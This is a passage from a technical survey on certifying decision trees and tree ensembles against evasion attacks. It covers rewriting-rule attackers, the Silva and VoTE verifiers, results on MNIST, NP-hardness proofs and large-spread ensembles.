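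These rates are for individual people. A guarantee for all possible people is usually impossible if similarity allows small numerical differences. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that counterexamples are inevitable whenever a decision boundary depends on a continuous feature. For instance, the running tree separates (5, 8) from (5.001, 8).

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) also uses programs to describe changes to text. Users can define transformations such as deleting a character or replacing a word with a synonym. Each transformation has its own limit on how often the attacker can apply it, with no common budget.

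### Three guarantees for the same kind of tree

The table compares the numbers of uncertified instances under maximum changes with those that Calzavara and colleagues obtained for rewriting rules with trace partitioning. All results are for trees with 256 leaves and use polyhedra.

| Data set | Maximum change | Rules, smallest budget | Rules, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 492 | 462 (budget 10) | 636 (budget 60) |
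| House | 266 | 246 (budget 10) | 364 (budget 40) |
| Wine | 372 | 361 (budget 10) | 500 (budget 60) |

The maximum-change attacker does not rank between the two rule-based ones, because each kind can make changes that the other can't. On Census, the maximum-change attacker can change all four features at once, which would take 30 units under the rules. But it can raise capital gain by only 200, whereas a rule-based attacker can raise it by 400 with 10 units. With 60 units, the rule-based attacker can use every rule and have 30 units left, but it can never lower anyone's age.

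The running tree shows the same effect. If an attacker can change each feature by up to 1 in either direction, (7, 8) is safe, because x1 stays at 6 or above and x2 at 9 or below. But the rule-based attacker with a budget of 10 can lower x1 to 5 and flip the label. Neither certificate implies the other, because the results are reversed for (5, 8), which has the label +1. The rules only lower x1 and raise x2, so they cannot change this label, but the first attacker can raise x1 to 6 and change it to −1.

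A certificate carries over only to an attacker who can reach a subset of the same inputs. A budget of 60 allows everything that a budget of 10 does, so the two Census counts for rules are comparable. The larger budget adds 174 uncertified instances. An instance certified against both the rules and the maximum change is safe against each attacker separately, but it may still be unsafe against one who can combine the two kinds of change.

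### How realistic are the rules?

A single distance limit works poorly when a record mixes numbers and categories. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that the usual Euclidean limit either nearly rules out changes of category or allows very large numerical changes. With one-hot encoding, a change of category turns one feature from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Any limit that permits this also lets the attacker move a standardised numerical feature by 1.41 standard deviations. Rewriting rules avoid the problem because they give each change its own size, direction and cost.

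Distances are still common. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 34 used them as an attack objective, probably because they fit existing methods and no standard alternative exists. Only 28 enforced any ties between features, and 13 of those also enforced valid data types and unchangeable features. Distances also make it easy for two research groups to test their models against the same attacker, because a single number describes it.

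When perturbations are written as rules, someone has to decide which changes are possible and what each one costs the attacker. The Census attacker in ML-Cert's experiments can raise a person's age, while Dyrmishi and colleagues give age as an example of a feature attackers cannot change. Both choices are defensible, since nobody can change their age but many people could misstate it on a form, and the right choice depends on whether the lender checks. Dyrmishi and colleagues also give the wine quality data as an example of a data set without a clear adversary.

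A relationship between features found in the data should restrict the attacker only if the deployed system enforces it. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses an attack called CaFA, which extracts such relationships from the data because they are hard to specify by hand. This is risky for certification, since a pattern may hold in all past records only because those applicants were honest. If the perturbation program discards every run that breaks the pattern, the certificate does not cover attacks that the system would accept.

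Unrestricted changes also cause problems. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which uses nearly 400,000 loan records, warns that they easily produce unrealistic applicants and confuse claims about robustness. In November 2026, Silva, Maia and colleagues introduced the testing tool AURORA in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. It compromises by giving less weight to implausible attacks. An attack counts fully up to a threshold distance and only a tenth as much at twice that distance. For numerical features, the threshold is the sum of their median values, but a median describes how large the values usually are rather than how far an attacker could move them.

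A certificate cannot use such weights, because an instance either belongs to A(x) or does not. The closest equivalent is to report the certified loss for a series of increasing budgets, as Calzavara and colleagues do, so that readers can choose the budget they find plausible.

Experts also disagree about changes that alter the correct label. The loss under attack assumes that this label stays the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that changing an applicant's status from employed to unemployed may rightly lead to a rejection. They also cite Kireev and colleagues' argument that a threat is real whenever a feasible change gets attackers what they want, even if the correct label changes. Accepting this argument would require specifying which predictions the attacker must not obtain, because comparing predictions with the original label would not be enough.

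Urban and Miné note that the guarantees of model checking hold for the model and not for the original system, and the same limit applies here. A user who is unsure about a rule can allow the larger change, since the certificate will also cover the smaller one, but more instances will go uncertified. Without trace partitioning, ML-Cert largely ignores the rules' preconditions, which left an extra 2.5% of the test set uncertified for the House tree at a budget of 40.

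## Tree ensembles

Forests and boosted trees usually predict better than a single tree, so most users would want to certify them. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* describes them as a possible extension, which would translate every tree into code and then add a step that combines the predictions. It calls the remaining work "essentially an engineering effort". Calzavara and colleagues repeat the proposal in the ML-Cert article, but neither tool supports ensembles. The translation is easy, but the analysis is harder because combining the predictions makes the trees' branches rejoin, which never happens in a single tree.

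### Score totals as a program

In a forest with majority voting, each tree casts one vote and the most frequent label wins. Other forests average the trees' scores for each label. In a boosted ensemble, each tree returns a number, and the model adds the numbers up and compares the total with a threshold τ:

T(x) = +1 if t1(x) + ... + tm(x) ≥ τ, and −1 otherwise.

Many boosted models first convert the total into a probability. The conversion is increasing, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the total. Majority voting between two labels is a special case in which each tree returns +1 or −1 and τ is 0.

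Here is an ensemble of two trees with one split each:

```
predict(x1, x2):
    s = 0

    if x1 <= 5:    s = s + 2      # first tree
    else:          s = s - 2

    if x1 <= 5.5:  s = s - 3      # second tree
    else:          s = s + 1

    if s >= 0:  return +1
    else:       return -1
```

With a budget of 10, the attacker in the running example can move the first feature, x1, of (6, 8) anywhere between 4 and 6. The total is −1 up to x1 = 5, −5 between 5 and 5.5, and −1 above 5.5. It is always negative, so the label is always −1 and the instance is robust.

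An analyser that joins the two branches of the first tree cannot prove this. In the interval domain, s lies in [−2, 2] after the join. The second tree adds 1 on the branch x1 > 5.5, so the computed upper bound on the total is 3. No input can reach 3, because it would need x1 ≤ 5 in the first tree and x1 > 5.5 in the second.

Polyhedra do better, because they relate s to x1, but they still raise a false alarm. After the first tree, the program can be in the state x1 = 5, s = 2 or the state x1 = 6, s = −2. The join contains their weighted averages, and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give x1 = 5.6, s = −0.4. This state passes the test x1 > 5.5, so the total becomes 0.6 and the label is +1.

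The analyser can avoid the join by keeping a separate state for each combination of leaves, as trace partitioning does for the attacker's rules. There are four combinations here, and the state for the one that causes the false alarm is empty. But 100 trees with one split each have 2^100 combinations.

Most of these combinations may also be empty. If all 100 splits test the same feature, at most 101 combinations are possible, one for each interval between thresholds. If the splits are spread evenly over four features that the attacker can change, the limit is 26^4, or 456,976. An ensemble that classifies images may test hundreds of pixels, all of which the attacker can change, and the limit is then too large to help in practice.

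### How Silva splits the input region

Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, split the input region only where the label is still in doubt. Their tool, Silva, works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every altered instance.
2. In each tree, find the reachable leaves, meaning those whose boxes overlap the current region.
3. Take the lowest and highest score among each tree's reachable leaves, and add these ranges up over all trees. The result is the abstract score of the region.
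4. If the abstract score allows only the original label, the region is safe. If it rules out the original label, every instance in the region is a counterexample and the search ends.
5. Otherwise, split the region along the reachable leaves of the next tree and return to step 2 for each part.

With more than two labels, each label has its own range of possible scores, and Silva discards a label if its highest score is below the lowest score of another. In Ranzato and Zanella's example, four labels have the ranges [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4], and Silva keeps only the first and third.

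For the two-tree ensemble and the instance (6, 8), one round of splitting is enough:

| Range of x1 | First tree | Second tree | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 6] | [−2, 2] | [−3, 1] | [−5, 3] | undecided |
| [4, 5] | 2 | −3 | −1 | safe |
| (5, 6] | −2 | [−3, 1] | [−5, −1] | safe |

Silva never has to split at 5.5, because the total is negative on both sides of that threshold. Skipping this split saves work compared with listing all combinations of leaves.

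Ranzato and Zanella prove that if the abstract domain represents every split of every tree exactly, the method is complete, meaning that it certifies an ensemble as stable on the starting region if and only if the ensemble is stable there. This is because a region that has gone through all the trees lies inside a single leaf of each, so its total is one exact number. Boxes represent splits of the form xi ≤ k exactly if they can have open sides. Trees that compare two features, as in x1 − x2 ≤ k, would need octagons.

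The theorem does not limit the running time. In the worst case, the number of regions still multiplies with every tree.

### Results on MNIST and a disputed comparison

Ranzato and Zanella tested Silva on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The attacker could change the brightness of each pixel by at most one level on a scale from 0 to 255, which allows up to 3^784 versions of an image. The table shows some results for the 10,000 test images. The ± ranges account for images that Silva did not finish analyzing within a time limit.

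| Model | Trees | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Robust | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5 | 25 | 91.3% | 27.9% | 0.8 s |
| Random forest | 25 | 25 | 96.2% | 39.3% | 29 s |
| Random forest | 50 | 25 | 96.5% | 43.0 ± 1.5% | 874 s |
| Boosted trees | 50 | 10 | 95.6% | 94.0% | 1 s |
| Boosted trees | 100 | 10 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 147 s |
| Boosted trees | 150 | 10 | 96.7% | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 9,459 s |

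The forests and the boosted trees are about equally accurate, but a change too small to see can flip more than half of the forests' predictions. Boosted trees are not always more stable, since Ranzato and Zanella found the forests more stable on a data set of electric motor signals, where they used different boosting software.

On the motor data, the running time also rose sharply with the number of trees. Silva took 108 seconds to check 20 boosted trees of depth 7 on the test set, and almost seven hours to check 30. Even with 30 trees, it decided 99% of the instances in less than 30 seconds each.

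VoTE, a verifier by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, also splits boxes tree by tree. Ranzato and Zanella reported that Silva was 1.7 times as fast as VoTE on a forest of 50 trees and 6.6 times as fast on 100 boosted trees. However, they ran Silva on models they had trained themselves with the settings from the VoTE paper, and compared the results with VoTE's results on different models. They could not explain why the robustness figures differed by up to 3.6 percentage points.

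In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) repeated the comparison on Silva's own models, using the same computer and the same 60-second limit per image.

| Model | Silva, time | VoTE, time | Silva, memory | VoTE, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51,344 MB | 127 MB |
| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51,328 MB | 68 MB |
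| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 136 s | 83 s | 9,591 MB | 155 MB |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34,589 MB | 231 MB |

Each group found its own tool faster, but the later comparison is fairer. Whenever both tools solved the same number of images, they reported the same number of robust ones, so the earlier disagreement probably came from the different models. The difference in memory use is consistent with the two algorithms. VoTE follows one region through the trees before starting the next, so its memory use is proportional to the number of trees, while Silva's published algorithm stores all the current regions at once.

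VoTE also lets users check other requirements on the output instead of robustness. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted trees to imitate a collision avoidance system for aircraft, using only samples that met all ten of its safety requirements. VoTE still found violations of four requirements in the trained models.

### A polyhedron as the starting shape

Silva's guarantee holds against an attacker only if the starting shape covers all of A(x). The first stage of TreeCert computes such a shape, the attacker's polyhedron, for any perturbation program. Silva's algorithm could start from this polyhedron instead of a box, because Ranzato and Zanella formulated their method for any abstract domain that can intersect shapes and recognise empty ones, and polyhedra with strict inequalities represent every split exactly. To find the reachable leaves, the analyser would have to solve a linear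 feasibility problem for each leaf, whereas Silva only compares bounds.

The combined method's answer would be complete for the polyhedron but not for A(x). This can happen even with an ensemble of one tree. In an earlier example, a tree assigned +1 only where x1 ≤ 4.9 and x2 > 8.2, and the polyhedron for (6, 8) contained (4.5, 8.4), which the attacker cannot reach. The combined method would correctly report that the tree is unstable on the polyhedron, but the report would be a false alarm. Splitting the polyhedron further would not help, since the unreachable point belongs to the starting shape. This combination is an inference from the two sets of theorems, and neither research group has reported testing it.

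In the published experiments, the rewriting rules make A(x) a union of boxes, one for each permitted combination of rule counts. Silva or VoTE could check these boxes one at a time without modification, and this simpler method would be complete for A(x) itself. The instance (6, 8) needs only three checks, because three of its six boxes contain the others.

The Census attacker has 588 possible combinations within a budget of 60. If each use of a rule can also make a smaller change, down to zero, only the 140 combinations that use the whole budget need checking. The verifier then runs at most 140 times per instance, which may be acceptable for small ensembles. This method is also untested.

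### NP-completeness

Unless P = NP, no improvement can make these tools fast on every ensemble. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* reports that Kantchelian and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete for attackers bounded by an Lp norm, and that later work largely extended the result to ensembles of trees with a single split. An attack is easy to check once found, but finding one can require searching exponentially many combinations of leaves.

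Rewriting rules do not make the problem easier, because they can express a maximum change per feature. For an instance x with d features, the construction gives each feature a rule of cost 1 with the precondition [xi, xi] and the magnitude [−ε, ε], and sets the budget to d. Any nonzero change moves a feature off its original value, so its rule no longer applies. The attacker can therefore change each feature once by up to ε, exactly as an L∞ attacker can. A fast method for all rule-based attackers would thus also solve the NP-hard L∞ problem.

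### Trees that do not share thresholds

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* restricts the models to avoid the hard cases, which arise when several trees test the same feature at nearby thresholds. In the paper's example, three trees vote, and they test x1 at 10, 12 and 17. The instance has x1 = 11, and an attacker can change x1 by up to 2. Lowering x1 to 10 flips the tree with threshold 10, and raising it above 12 flips the tree with threshold 12. The ensemble is still robust because no single change flips both, but checking each tree separately would show only that two of the three are vulnerable.

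An ensemble is large-spread if the thresholds for the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change the attacker can make. Changing a feature can then cross thresholds in at most one tree, so the verifier can analyse each tree separately and combine the results. With majority voting and m trees, where m is odd, it finds the smallest change that flips each tree, sorts these changes by size, and checks whether the (m + 1)/2 smallest together fit within the attacker's limit. The running time is O(N + m log m), where N is the total number of nodes.

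Ordinary training almost never produces such an ensemble. In preliminary experiments, any two trees of an ordinary forest violated the condition. The training algorithm for these ensembles therefore selects trees with few conflicts and shifts their thresholds until the thresholds are far enough apart.

Boosted ensembles need a different calculation because the trees' scores differ in size. An attacker may prefer to flip one tree with a large score rather than two with small scores, even if the one is harder to flip. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and colleagues show that the L∞ case remains easy because the limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker can therefore take the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree, and the verifier finds these leaves in linear time.

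For the other Lp norms, which limit the combined size of the changes, they prove that the problem is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. It becomes a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item is an attack on one tree, its value is the resulting change in the score, and its weight is the size of the perturbation. A standard method solves such problems quickly if the weights are small whole numbers.

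In tests with two classes of clothing images, large-spread boosted trees, which are restricted for L∞ attackers, were as accurate as ordinary ones, at 0.97. With a limit of 10 seconds per image, Silva could only place an ordinary model's robustness against the strongest L∞ attacker between 0.47 and 0.89, while the new verifier computed an exact value of 0.88 for the large-spread model. Checking 500 images took Silva 3,448 seconds on an ordinary model and the new verifier 4 seconds on a large-spread model of the same size. On two classes of MNIST digits, however, Silva was at least as fast. The restriction also sometimes reduced accuracy, which fell from 0.99 to 0.96 on a spam data set when the attacker could change up to three features.

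### Large-spread ensembles and a common budget

These theorems concern norms, but one can adapt their arguments to rewriting rules. Suppose that each feature has one rule, and that thresholds for the same feature in different trees are farther apart than the length of the range over which the attacker can move that feature. Then attacks on different trees use different features, and their costs add up. For the attacker in the running example, with a budget of 10, this range has a length of at most 2 for either feature.

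The fast method still works with majority voting. The cost of reaching a leaf is the number of rule uses needed times the cost per use, summed over all features. The verifier finds the lowest-cost wrong leaf in each tree, adds up the (m + 1)/2 lowest of these costs, and compares the sum with K.

With boosted trees, the problem is NP-hard again. The proof in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* starts from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the given whole numbers s1, ..., sm add up to exactly G. The version for rules is even simpler:

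1. Each number si gets its own feature, which starts at 0, and a rule of cost si that can raise the feature from 0 to 1 once.
2. Each number also gets a tree that returns si if its feature exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
3. The budget is G, and the ensemble predicts the wrong label if the total is at least G.

Raising the total uses up an equal amount of the attacker's budget. The budget keeps the total at or below G, and the attack needs a total of at least G, so it succeeds only if some of the numbers add up to exactly G. Spreading the thresholds farther apart cannot help because no two trees share a feature.

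The knapsack method still works, and it suits whole-number costs. Suppose using r1 once adds 3 to the total and costs 5 units, while using r2 twice adds 4 and costs 8 units. Together they exceed a budget of 10, so the largest gain is 4. A verifier that ignored the shared budget would compute a gain of 7. For 100 trees and a budget of 60, the method fills a table of only 101 × 61 = 6,161 entries. These extensions to rules are derivations that still need a full proof and an implementation.

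### Input sets beyond boxes

Recent ensemble verifiers can check more kinds of requirements, but many still take a box as the input set. Calzavara and colleagues tested whether the scores of their boosted trees on Twitter spam stayed within set limits when a single easily altered feature took any value, when all such features did, and when every feature changed by a small multiple of its standard deviation. The models met all three limits on every test instance, and each input set is a box, possibly unbounded.

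Veritas, a search tool for tree ensembles, has the same restriction. This was too limiting for Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, who verify policies in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. A policy chooses an action in each state of a system, and they must check whether it can choose a certain action in some state that satisfies linear constraints such as y − x = 3.

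Jain and colleagues solve this by expressing the constraints as additional trees. If the variables are bounded integers, one can list every assignment that violates a constraint, such as x = 1 and y = 3 for the constraint y − x = 3. Each violating assignment gets a tree that returns a large negative score for the action in question on that assignment and 0 everywhere else. The penalty equals the difference between the lowest and highest possible totals, so the action can never win in a forbidden state. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint, which they consider acceptable because their constraints usually contain few variables. With this encoding, Veritas was much faster than two general-purpose solvers.

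The same idea would suit the attacker's budget, because a decision tree can describe any finite union of boxes. For (6, 8), the search would cover the box [4, 6] × [8, 10], and one extra tree would penalise the label +1 wherever the attacker cannot go:

```
if x2 <= 8:         score 0
else if x1 < 5:     score -1000
else if x2 <= 9:    score 0
else if x1 < 6:     score -1000
else:               score 0
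```

The score is 0 exactly on A((6, 8)). If the other trees' scores are small compared with 1,000, the enlarged ensemble can reach the label +1 within the box only through a real attack. A box-based verifier would then give a complete answer for the rule-based attacker in a single run. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the extra tree grows with the number of boxes. The tree also cannot exactly represent a linear relation between continuous features, such as a total debt that equals the sum of two other features, because finitely many splits on single features can only approximate a sloping line. For attackers that must preserve such a relation, a polyhedron remains the better starting shape.
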